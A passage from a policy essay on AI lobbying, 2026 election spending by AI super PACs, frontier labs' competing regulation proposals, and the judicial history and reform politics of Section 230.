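| Child-safety groups | Duties to protect minors who use chatbots, and families' right to sue | The states' power to add stricter duties |
| Unions | Human control of some jobs, and performers' consent to digital copies | Bargaining over each new use of AI at work |
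| State officials | The states' authority to regulate AI | The content of their own laws |
| Safety organisations | Outside testing and incident reports for the strongest models | Thresholds and standards, so that regulators can tighten them |

These groups overlap. Investors who dislike safety duties often fund open-weight companies too. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California's governor to sign a bill on catastrophic risks from large models, a subject outside its usual work, but he vetoed it.

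Child-safety groups, unions, state officials and safety organisations all have reason to oppose a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and this may be the only thing they all agree on. Such an alliance can block a bill more easily than it can draft one. If Congress added strong federal protections for children to such a law, the child-safety groups, who are among the alliance's most popular members, might leave.

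Besides money, access to lawmakers can be an advantage in these contests. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that they shaped what senators regarded as feasible before anyone had drafted much law. Six hearings of one subcommittee are limited evidence, and not all the industry witnesses opposed regulation. At the first hearing, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models.

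### What the campaign money bought

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related spending on congressional races in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

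Leading the Future (2026) declared $50.3 million in receipts and $11.0 million in spending in its first official report, which covers August to December 2025. By April it was announcing a total of more than $140 million, including its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check such totals. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the technology industry's election money, notes that the network includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Public First's parent organisation is the same kind of nonprofit, though Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million gift to it. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint alleging that two of Leading the Future's committees unlawfully concealed whom they were paying.

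The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for the largest AI developers. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him, and Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) reports that the other network's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending in all primaries at $50.7 million, so more than two-fifths of it went to this race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating a prominent opponent did not gain Leading the Future an ally on the issue.

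After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a close race supported Darline Graham, the Republican in South Carolina's Senate contest. Stan puts the sum at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

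Public First's record was mixed. It spent about $960,000 supporting the Republican Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, but he lost in November. In Colorado, it spent about $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent, and he lost. Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas.

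These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI law. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had supported them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

Win rates are even less informative. Leading the Future copied its model from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates Fairshake's safe races from its competitive ones. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Combining the two groups gives a success rate above 90%, but most of those wins went to candidates who were already favoured to win.

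Those cheques may still buy access. In an experiment that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between members of Congress and local supporters. Senior officials were more than three times as likely to attend when the request identified the supporters as campaign donors. Money spent on safe seats buys access to people who will be in office for years. Large attacks on a few opponents may also make others hesitate. White thinks this fear is the main source of Fairshake's influence in Congress, and that Fairshake's losses have reduced it. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

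Meta, the owner of Facebook, committed $65 million to state elections through four super PACs, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Quartz quotes a Meta vice-president who complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, including races for the legislature. Spending across states is hard to total because each state keeps its own records. A state seat is also much cheaper than one in Congress, so $65 million may go further there.

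Some of the money that alarmed people had not appeared by mid-2026. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no federal election spending by Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump group.

### The laboratories divide

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

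On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed a looser plan, in which laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure was perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. So even the companies that want limits disagree about what to measure, and a statute that named either side's measure would fix that choice in law along with the limit.

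Greg Brockman supports the proposal, but the filings also show him and Anna Brockman among the four donors who supplied nearly all the money for Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. The two positions can coexist, since someone may favour a few firm limits on superhuman systems and very little law on everything else. But legislators trying to learn what OpenAI's leadership wants would draw different conclusions from the proposal and the donations.

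David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Critics had said much the same of Altman's licensing idea in 2023. The charge has a serious economic argument behind it. Outside testing that cost $50 million a year would take 0.5% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 50% at one with $100 million. Exempting smaller developers would avoid most of this problem, though a growing company would still face the cost once it became too large for the exemption.

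Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation well. A compulsory wait after building a much stronger model most restricts the leading developer, and gives competitors two or three months to catch up. Stigler's airlines wanted a board that kept newcomers out, whereas this rule would hold back the leader itself. The power to block training is more worrying, because its effect would depend on who advised the officials and whether a new entrant could present its case to them.

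The charge also applies to the other camp. An industry that pays for a campaign to replace strict state laws with one light federal law is trying to acquire regulation for its own benefit, as Stigler described. It is more useful to check who may enter the market under a bill, who writes the tests, and how anyone could change them later, because guessing at motives cannot settle the question.

### A regulator as a target

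Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thinks capture by AI companies is not the main danger. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for legal barriers against competitors in recent decades. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and financial advisers, who are among the best-organised interests in the country, have more reason to do so if AI can do much of their work.

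A single regulator with broad power over AI would give interest groups one place to apply pressure, which Ball calls a "legal chokepoint". A profession could ask for a rule requiring a licensed human to review any AI output that competes with its members' work, rather than a ban. Ball cites a Nevada bill with such a clause. Each rule might sound prudent, but together they could cancel much of the benefit of cheap expertise. Olson's logic suggests that the rules would be hard to remove, because patients and clients would each lose a little while the profession kept its fees.

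Professions have fought software before. In 2008 the North Carolina State Bar told LegalZoom, a website that sells standard legal documents, to stop offering them in the state, and the two sides settled only seven years later. The Bar didn't need an AI regulator to do this, which is the main weakness in Ball's argument. Licensing boards and state legislatures already give professions plenty of places to lobby, and a national regulator with a narrow mandate, such as one confined to catastrophic risks, would have no power to protect lawyers' fees. Ball accepts that these pressures threaten any regulation of almost any technology, but claims that a central, general-purpose regulator makes them worse.

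Ball would instead let the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. Legislatures would still handle conflicts between professions and consumers, as Ball thinks they should. Competition might keep the certifiers from stagnating, but it could also make them lenient, so Ball proposes safeguards against that.

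Protection from lawsuits would be so valuable to certified companies that they would have strong reason to defend it even if the certification became worthless. Lobbying over Section 230 has followed a similar pattern. Through this kind of policy feedback, a certification scheme meant to avoid locking in one rule could lock in another, unless the protection expired or depended on results.

### Stalemate, reversal or compromise

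The five firms' opponents in AI policy have money, whereas Olson's theory predicts that the firms will win because nobody will pay for the other side. Anthropic and some of its employees fund Public First, copyright owners can afford long lawsuits, and state attorneys general have public budgets. With money on both sides, each coalition could undo the other's victories, so the early rules might not become fixed.

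The best general evidence suggests that policy usually stays the same despite lobbying. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington. After four years, policy on about 60% of the issues had not changed. The richer side did not win much more often than the poorer one, partly because wealthy groups had wealthy opponents.

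Congress has followed that pattern on AI. By early December 2026 it had enacted neither the national rulebook that Leading the Future wants nor the safety duties that Public First wants. The states have compromised more. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's lighter law, and Colorado's legislature postponed its own broad AI law before it took effect. Few of these laws have been reversed outright, but most are too new for that to mean much.

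A stalemate in Congress protects whatever is already in force. At present that is a collection of state laws, which fifty legislatures can still amend, so many of the rules can still change. A federal statute would be harder to change. If Leading the Future obtained its national rulebook in a single favourable year, its opponents would need 60 Senate votes to get a repeal past a filibuster. The rulebook could then stay in force for a decade while two well-funded networks blocked each other's proposals. A strict licensing law would be just as hard to repeal if the safety groups won one first.

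## How courts turned Section 230 into a broad immunity

Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress wrote it largely to undo one libel ruling by a New York trial judge. Within twenty years, courts had used it to dismiss claims about forged autographs, housing discrimination and sex trafficking, although Congress had not changed the law's central sentence. *Section 230* (Dickinson, 2025) traces how this happened and argues that such broad immunity was "far from inevitable".

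### From bookshops to bulletin boards

Under the old law of defamation, anyone who repeated a false and damaging statement was as liable as the person who first made it, even if they had no reason to doubt it. Mass media made this rule hard to keep. A local newspaper could not check every story that the Associated Press sent by telegraph, and in 1933 Florida's supreme court declined to hold a newspaper liable for a defamatory dispatch. Other courts came to agree and later extended the exception to radio and television. Booksellers and other distributors had similar protection and were liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the material was defamatory.

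The first big internet case followed the same approach. CompuServe, a dial-up service, carried a newsletter called *Rumorville* that another company produced. *Rumorville* allegedly called a new competitor a "start-up scam", and the competitor's developer, Cubby, sued CompuServe and the newsletter's author. A federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe won because it had no chance to review the newsletter before it went online and there was no evidence that it knew about the statements.

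CompuServe's rival Prodigy marketed itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that scanned postings for offensive language, and "board leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an unknown user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million.

In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Judge Ain (1995) agreed that bulletin boards should generally have the same protection as bookshops. But Ain found that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by choosing to control its content. Prodigy objected that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. Others feared that the ruling would push services to stop moderating. Ain thought the market would prevent this, because customers who wanted a supervised service would pay enough to cover the extra legal risk.

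The ruling had little legal force. It left for trial whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care (Kovaka, *MediaLawLetter June 1995*, 1995). There was no trial, because Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit in October 1995 and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the decision, according to a notice from the press-freedom group RCFP, *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). By then Congress was working on a law to override the ruling.

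### What Congress passed

Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, thought the two New York rulings rewarded the wrong behavior, since a service that removed nothing was legally safer than one that tried to moderate its boards. They introduced a bill a little over a month after Ain's decision, and in August 1995 the House voted 420–4 to add it to a large telecommunications bill. Senator James Exon of Nebraska wanted to make it a crime to knowingly give minors access to indecent material online. His proposal, the Communications Decency Act, went into the same package, and Cox and Wyden's clause became part of that act.

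President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on February 8, 1996. Section 230 attracted little debate, which Dickinson attributes to the small size of the internet industry and the technical nature of the clause. In June 1997 the Supreme Court held in *Reno v. ACLU* that Exon's ban on indecent material violated the First Amendment. The decision struck down most of the Decency Act but left Section 230 in force.

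Under Section 230's central sentence, the 26-word subsection (c)(1), no online service or user may be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" party. Subsection (c)(2) protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Both subsections come under a heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening.

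Congress did not define "publisher" or explain how the two subsections fit together. Almost any reading would have protected Prodigy, so courts could not use the case that prompted the law to decide how much further the protection went. Dickinson identifies three steps by which courts broadened the immunity.

### Immunity without moderation

Courts could have limited the protection to services that made some effort to screen content. On this reading, (c)(2) provides the main protection, and (c)(1) only restates the older rule that a company that merely carries other people's words is not their publisher. The bill's history gives this reading some support. In Cox and Wyden's original bill, the words of (c)(1) came directly after the "Good Samaritan" heading and did not form a separate paragraph. Cox told the House that the measure would protect anyone who "takes steps to screen indecency and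 offensive material".

But (c)(1) contains no such condition, and courts declined to add one. The Supreme Court of California gave the best defence of this choice in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006). It reasoned that the two subsections deal with different plaintiffs, since (c)(1) covers claims by people harmed by a post that stayed up, and (c)(2) covers claims by people who object that a service took something down. The court also thought Congress wanted moderation to be voluntary, so a service that never attempted it was still immune.

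Broad immunity is an odd result for a clause that Congress meant to encourage screening. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, observed in 2003 that a service protected from liability whether or not it moderates has reason to be indifferent to what it carries. Section 230 does not require services to moderate, though many do so anyway to keep users and advertisers.

### Immunity despite knowledge

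The next step began on April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, when someone posted a hoax advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it and used that number for his business. Zeran complained to AOL the same day, but more advertisements followed. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and the next day an Oklahoma City radio announcer urged listeners to call the number. Zeran never sued the hoaxer, who he said could not be identified because AOL kept poor records. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly and failing to block new ones.

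Zeran's lawyers argued for a narrower reading, under which a service could still be liable as a distributor once it knew about a defamatory post, as AOL did after Zeran's first call. They noted that libel law had long distinguished publishers from distributors, and that Congress had mentioned only publishers. The House debate fits this reading fairly well. Cox explained that CompuServe had won because it "was not the publisher or editor" of the material, and the sponsors criticized only the Prodigy ruling.

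The federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states rejected the argument in November 1997, in *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*. Wilkinson (1997) wrote for a unanimous panel that every libel claim requires a publication, so a distributor is a kind of publisher, though the law holds it to a less strict standard. A leading treatise on injury law used the word "publisher" the same way.

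Wilkinson also had a practical reason. If a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would have to investigate each one quickly and guess whether a court would find the post defamatory. The service could owe damages for keeping the post but not for deleting it, so anyone could get lawful speech removed by complaining. A service that looked for bad posts would also find more of them and so be liable more often. That would discourage moderation, as Ain's ruling had.

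An early critique, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, objected that the court had found a broad aim of promoting free speech in a law meant to encourage screening. That criticism is too harsh, because Congress wrote in Section 230 that the internet was a forum for diverse political debate and should stay free of regulation. A better objection is that the court had no evidence about how services would respond to complaints, because it decided the case on the written claims before either side could present any. Congress chose a different rule for copyright in 1998, when it required services to remove infringing material promptly after notice and gave users a way to contest the removal. People have misused that system to suppress lawful material, which partly supports Wilkinson's fear, but its adoption shows that Congress did not consider liability after notice unworkable.

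Timing also helped AOL. The hoax took place before Section 230 existed, but the court applied it because Zeran didn't sue AOL until April 1996, ten weeks after the law took effect. He had sued the radio station in January. If he had sued AOL then too, another case would probably have been the first to test the clause on appeal.

### Claims that are not about publishing

Courts could still have limited the immunity to claims such as libel, where the wrongful act is publishing something. Wilkinson read the law broadly mainly because of the burden of checking what each user posts. A claim that a company designed a dangerous app, or knowingly took part in a crime, need not impose that burden.

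But Wilkinson had described an immunity to "any cause of action" that would make a service liable for information from its users. Zeran had called his lawsuit a negligence case although it was in substance about libel, and other plaintiffs could have relabelled their claims in the same way to avoid the immunity. Later courts therefore asked whether a claim, whatever its name, depended on treating the service as the publisher of someone else's material.

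That test protected services in many new settings, since most harm online involves something that a user wrote. In 2002 a California appeals court dismissed a suit by people who had bought sports memorabilia with allegedly forged autographs on eBay, reasoning that they were blaming eBay for the sellers' descriptions. Federal courts dismissed claims of housing discrimination, securities fraud and cyberstalking. In 2019 Wisconsin's supreme court held that the immunity covered Armslist, a site for gun advertisements, whether or not the site knew that people used it for illegal sales.

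### Doe v. Backpage

Backpage ran classified advertisements, including a section for escorts. Three young women said traffickers had sold them for sex through the site, beginning when each was 15. They sued under a federal law that lets victims recover money from anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a trafficking venture.

Their complaint was mainly about how Backpage had built and run the site. They alleged that it accepted anonymous payment, did not verify phone numbers, stripped photographs of the hidden data that show when and where they were taken, and removed police sting advertisements and posts from groups that helped victims. Its filter rejected the phrase "barely legal" but let the advertiser try again with "brly legal". One girl's parents demanded that Backpage remove her advertisements and found them still online a week later.

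*Jane Doe (1), et al v. Backpage.com, LLC, et al* (2016) reached the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, before any trial, so the judges had to assume that all this was true. Judge Bruce Selya acknowledged that the law required the court to "deny relief to plaintiffs whose circumstances evoke outrage". The court reasoned that the women would not have been harmed without the content of the advertisements, which the traffickers had supplied or ordered the women to supply. It treated Backpage's rules on phone numbers, photographs and forbidden words as editorial choices about what could appear and in what form.

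"Precedent cinches the matter," Selya wrote, referring to the same court's 2007 ruling on a message board for investors, where the plaintiffs complained that the site's design helped people spread false information about a company. The First Circuit also relied on *Zeran* for its definition of editorial functions. Courts had thus extended an argument from a case about a telephone hoax to a dispute over posts about a company, and then to a claim about child sex trafficking.

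All three of Dickinson's steps mattered. Backpage kept its immunity even though its screening was allegedly a sham, it allegedly knew what its customers were doing, and the claim was for taking part in a criminal business. Congress had debated libel and children's access to pornography in 1995, and passed the trafficking law only years later.

Courts could still have read the law more narrowly. In the 2006 California case, Justice Carlos Moreno had suggested that information does not come from "another" party when the service and the user plan the wrong together. But the women's lawyers did not dispute that the advertisements came from someone else, and the court refused to let outside groups raise the point for them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2017. Congress changed the law on trafficking claims in 2018 but left the general doctrine unchanged.

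### How one court's reading spread

*Zeran* bound federal judges in only five states. Other courts were free to disagree, but they mostly adopted its reasoning. By 2006, three more federal appeals courts and the Florida Supreme Court had done so.

The strongest challenge came from a California appeals court, in a case about a woman who reposted an article after one of its targets warned her that it was defamatory. The appeals court held that distributors were still liable once notified. The Supreme Court of California reversed and extended the immunity to individual users as well as companies. It spent most of its opinion defending *Zeran* on the merits, but it also argued that state judges should hesitate to reject federal rulings that are "numerous and consistent", and that a different rule in California would attract libel plaintiffs from elsewhere. These last two arguments grew stronger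 with each court that followed *Zeran*, an example of increasing returns. The judges admitted that protecting people who deliberately spread libel had "disturbing implications" and left any change to Congress.

The Supreme Court could have settled the question, but it declined to review *Zeran* in June 1998 and had still never interpreted Section 230 when Dickinson wrote in 2025. Lower courts therefore did most of the work of fixing the statute's meaning. They read the ambiguous text broadly within two years of its passage, and *stare decisis* and imitation then made that reading hard to change. The meaning of an undefined word in an early AI statute could become fixed in the same way if the first appeals court to interpret it were considering only a simple product.

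One statute cannot show how common this is. It is also hard to tell how much of *Zeran*'s influence came from its being first, because many judges found its reasoning persuasive.

### The case for the broad reading

Some lawyers think the courts read the statute correctly. Ballon (2017), in *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy*, recalls arguing in early 1996, well before the *Zeran* ruling, that the clause covered far more than defamation. In 2002 Congress extended the same protection to the operators of a new set of web addresses for children, and the responsible House committee, which included Cox, wrote that courts had "correctly interpreted section 230(c)", citing *Zeran*. The committee's view is some evidence of what the whole Congress meant in 1996, but not proof, because it came from one committee six years later.

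The legal scholar Goldman, in *Big Win For Free Speech Online In Backpage Lawsuit (Forbes Cross-Post)*, welcomed the 2016 decision as a victory for online speech. If plaintiffs could sue over a site's posting rules, a site that allowed anonymous posts might have to defend that rule in court whenever someone abused anonymity, which whistleblowers and victims of violence also need. Dickinson criticizes the doctrine but accepts that each step was a defensible reading of the text and that the immunity helped the young internet grow.

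The defence is most convincing for libel, where a service often cannot tell whether a complaint is justified. It is weaker for a claim like the one against Backpage, because the site could have verified phone numbers, or left the metadata in photographs for the police to find, without reading any advertisements.

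## Why Section 230 has lasted and where it is now being narrowed

Congress has amended Section 230 only twice in thirty years. A 1998 amendment required internet providers to tell customers that parental controls were available. In 2018, responding to the Backpage ruling, Congress removed part of the immunity. Members introduced over twenty bills to change or repeal the law in 2019 and 2020 alone, and have introduced many more since. None of those had become law by March 2026, when a Senate committee held a hearing to mark the law's thirtieth anniversary.

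### The one law that cut it back

Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) in 2018, 22 years after Section 230, by votes of 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. The law lets victims sue and states prosecute websites whose own conduct breaks the federal sex-trafficking law. FOSTA also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

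In 2013 the attorneys general of nearly every state asked Congress to let them bring criminal charges against sites like Backpage, almost five years before Congress changed the law. By 2017 the bill had advantages that most Section 230 bills lack. A Senate investigation had reported that Backpage edited advertisements to hide signs of crime, and nobody defended the offence the bill dealt with. The technology industry was also split. Its main lobby group, the Internet Association, at first opposed the Senate version but endorsed it in November 2017, after the sponsors narrowed it. Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, was one of the two senators who voted against the bill.

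The evidence on FOSTA's effects is mostly discouraging. The FBI seized Backpage five days before the president signed the law, and prosecutors relied on older criminal statutes. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once in about three years. It also found that much of the advertising had moved to sites hosted abroad, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence.

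Lawful services also reacted, with Craigslist closing its personal ads two days after the Senate vote. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online. About 72% said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and not random, and Backpage disappeared in the same month, so the survey cannot separate the law's effect from that of the site's closure. In 2022 a federal appeals court made the law less useful to victims by holding that they can sue a site only if the site itself knowingly took part in trafficking.

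Opponents of later bills have cited this record. The EARN IT Act would remove the immunity for claims about child sexual abuse material, a target as unpopular as Backpage was. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions of it in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate never voted on any of them. Civil-liberties groups warned that it would repeat FOSTA's mistakes and discourage encryption. FOSTA has also been hard to revisit. In 2019, several Democrats who thought it had endangered sex workers proposed a bill only to have the government study its effects, and that bill failed too.

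Congress has had more success passing new laws alongside Section 230 than amending it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Its sponsor Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the March 2026 hearing that the act protected victims "all without amending Section 230". California used the same method, layering, with its own email law.

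### Opposite complaints

Both presidential candidates in 2020, Joe Biden and Donald Trump, wanted Section 230 repealed, but it survived both their presidencies. Biden said that January that it should be revoked immediately. In December Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal the section, and Congress overrode the veto.

They disliked it for different reasons. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, some liberals object that it lets platforms ignore hate speech and extremism, while conservatives have complained that it protects platforms that censor right-wing views. Suppose 40 of 100 senators want platforms to remove more content, 40 want them to remove less, and 20 like the law as it is. Eighty senators are unhappy with the law, but an amendment requiring either change would lose 60 to 40.

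The hearing on March 18, 2026 followed this pattern. Two of the proposals would make the immunity conditional, but the conditions have little in common. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, wants platforms to lose it if they censor political speech after communicating with the government, according to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years*. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, preferred privacy and transparency laws, but if Congress did amend Section 230, she wanted the immunity to depend on platforms meeting standards for both and letting users take their data and contacts to a competitor. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, found little or no sign of agreement among the senators on what to change.

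To get around the deadlock, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in late 2025 that would end Section 230 two years after enactment. Companies that benefit from the immunity can now wait, because it stays in place unless Congress acts. The bill would make them bargain for a replacement before the immunity expired. A bipartisan House draft proposed the same approach in 2024 but did not advance.

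The plan works only if enough lawmakers would accept full repeal when bargaining fails, and fewer now seem willing to. Cruz once called for total repeal, but he told the hearing that repeal or a sunset could lead platforms to censor more to avoid lawsuits. Senators from both parties largely agreed. The Durbin-Graham bill had nine co-sponsors, two of them on Cruz's committee, but Roll Call reported in March that the committee had not begun to work through its text. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

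### The case that the alternatives are worse

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs a programme on platform regulation at Stanford, gave the fullest defence of the law at the hearing. Keller conceded that the law was "deeply unpopular" and badly written, and asked senators to judge each reform by whether it was constitutional and whether it would make things worse.

The First Amendment protects most hate speech and misinformation, so repealing Section 230 would not require platforms to remove it. Platforms would instead remove whatever might get them sued, including true accusations against powerful people. Keller pointed to the huge numbers of false complaints that services receive under copyright law, some from companies trying to silence competitors.

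Keller also argued that repeal would favour the largest companies. Veoh, a video site much like YouTube, faced similar copyright suits and won on similar grounds, but the litigation bankrupted it, whereas Google could afford to defend YouTube. On this view, the immunity is valuable mainly because it ends bad cases early, since a small company that has to go through a trial may not survive even if it wins.

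Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that the design of a reform matters but thought it "preposterous" to treat any reform as a catastrophe. He pointed out that Congress renews the law on the Federal Aviation Administration every five years, although flying has changed much less than the internet. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the text of Section 230 should never change, but it does not address Keller's point about particular bills, for which FOSTA provides some support.

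### Lobbying, disagreement or contentment

The industry defends Section 230, which NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called a "critical legal firewall" in a statement before the hearing. Congress has also tended to act only when the largest companies let it. FOSTA advanced after the Internet Association switched from opposing it to supporting it, and Meta and Google endorsed the Take It Down Act. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors, passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in July 2024. But Meta and others lobbied heavily against it, and House leaders never brought it to a vote.

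But lobbying probably can't explain the whole record. House leaders had their own free-speech concerns about the children's bill, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed it. Companies need little lobbying to stop a general reform of Section 230, because the reformers would vote down one another's proposals anyway. Lobbying seems to matter more for narrow bills with broad support, which a few well-placed opponents can block even when most members would vote for them.

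The law has also survived partly because people are content with it, or at least resigned to it. Cruz's change of mind suggests that some critics looked closely at repeal and decided they preferred the existing law. Restaurant reviews, comment sections and small forums all depend on the immunity, and hardly anyone in Congress proposes to get rid of them.

Section 230 is therefore a less clear example of a frozen rule than the 180-day line for stored email. It is in force and governs things its drafters never considered, but no single change to its general immunity has ever had the unanimous support that the House gave the email reform. It has lasted partly because many people want to keep it and partly because people disagree about what should replace it.

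### Judges who follow a rule they doubt

The Supreme Court could have settled the law's meaning without Congress. It came closest in *Gonzalez v. Google*, brought by the family of an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015. The family argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to users. At the argument in February 2023, Justice Elena Kagan said the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet" and wondered whether Congress should handle the problem. That May the Court disposed of the case in three pages without interpreting Section 230, because it had decided in a companion case that such terrorism claims failed anyway.

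The Court has since passed up several more chances to review Section 230. In 2024 it declined a case about a teacher who used Snapchat to groom a pupil. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch objected that platforms were using the law as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In 2025 it declined the case of a boy who had joined the dating app Grindr at 15 and said that four men he matched with had assaulted him, according to *Supreme Court rebuffs chance to evaluate scope of Section 230 legal shield* (CBS News). On May 18, 2026 it declined a case against X over child sexual abuse material on what was then Twitter, according to *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (Mealey's, 2026). Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case. A refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the lower courts' readings in force.

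*Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) shows how earlier rulings constrain lower-court judges. The plaintiffs were Rohingya, members of a persecuted minority in Myanmar, who alleged that Facebook's algorithms had promoted posts inciting violence against them and their villages. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, unanimously upheld the dismissal of their suit. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions treat promoting a post as part of publishing it, and a three-judge panel cannot overrule them.

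All three judges nevertheless thought the court had stretched the statute too far. Marsha Berzon, joined by William Fletcher, would have limited "publisher" to traditional decisions such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter something, which would have excluded recommending posts or connecting users. Ryan Nelson would have returned to the old distinction between publishers and distributors, which Zeran's lawyers had relied on in 1997.

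The lawyers Forster, Parker and colleagues point out that the two readings differ on the simple algorithms in this case. Nelson would still have protected them because they did not adapt to each user, but not today's personalised feeds. So without the precedent, the plaintiffs would probably have got past Section 230 by two votes to one. Berzon urged the full court to reconsider its earlier decisions, and the plaintiffs asked it to do so. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported Meta's opposition in June.

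### Suing over the product instead of the post

Courts that have narrowed Section 230 immunity have mostly done so without rejecting the old cases outright. Plaintiffs instead brought different kinds of claims, such as product liability. Under product liability law, the makers and sellers of a defective product are responsible for the harm it causes, and that duty need not depend on anything a user writes.

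The theory had its first big success in 2021. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed the user's speed, and parents said it had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because Snap could have removed the filter without monitoring users' messages.

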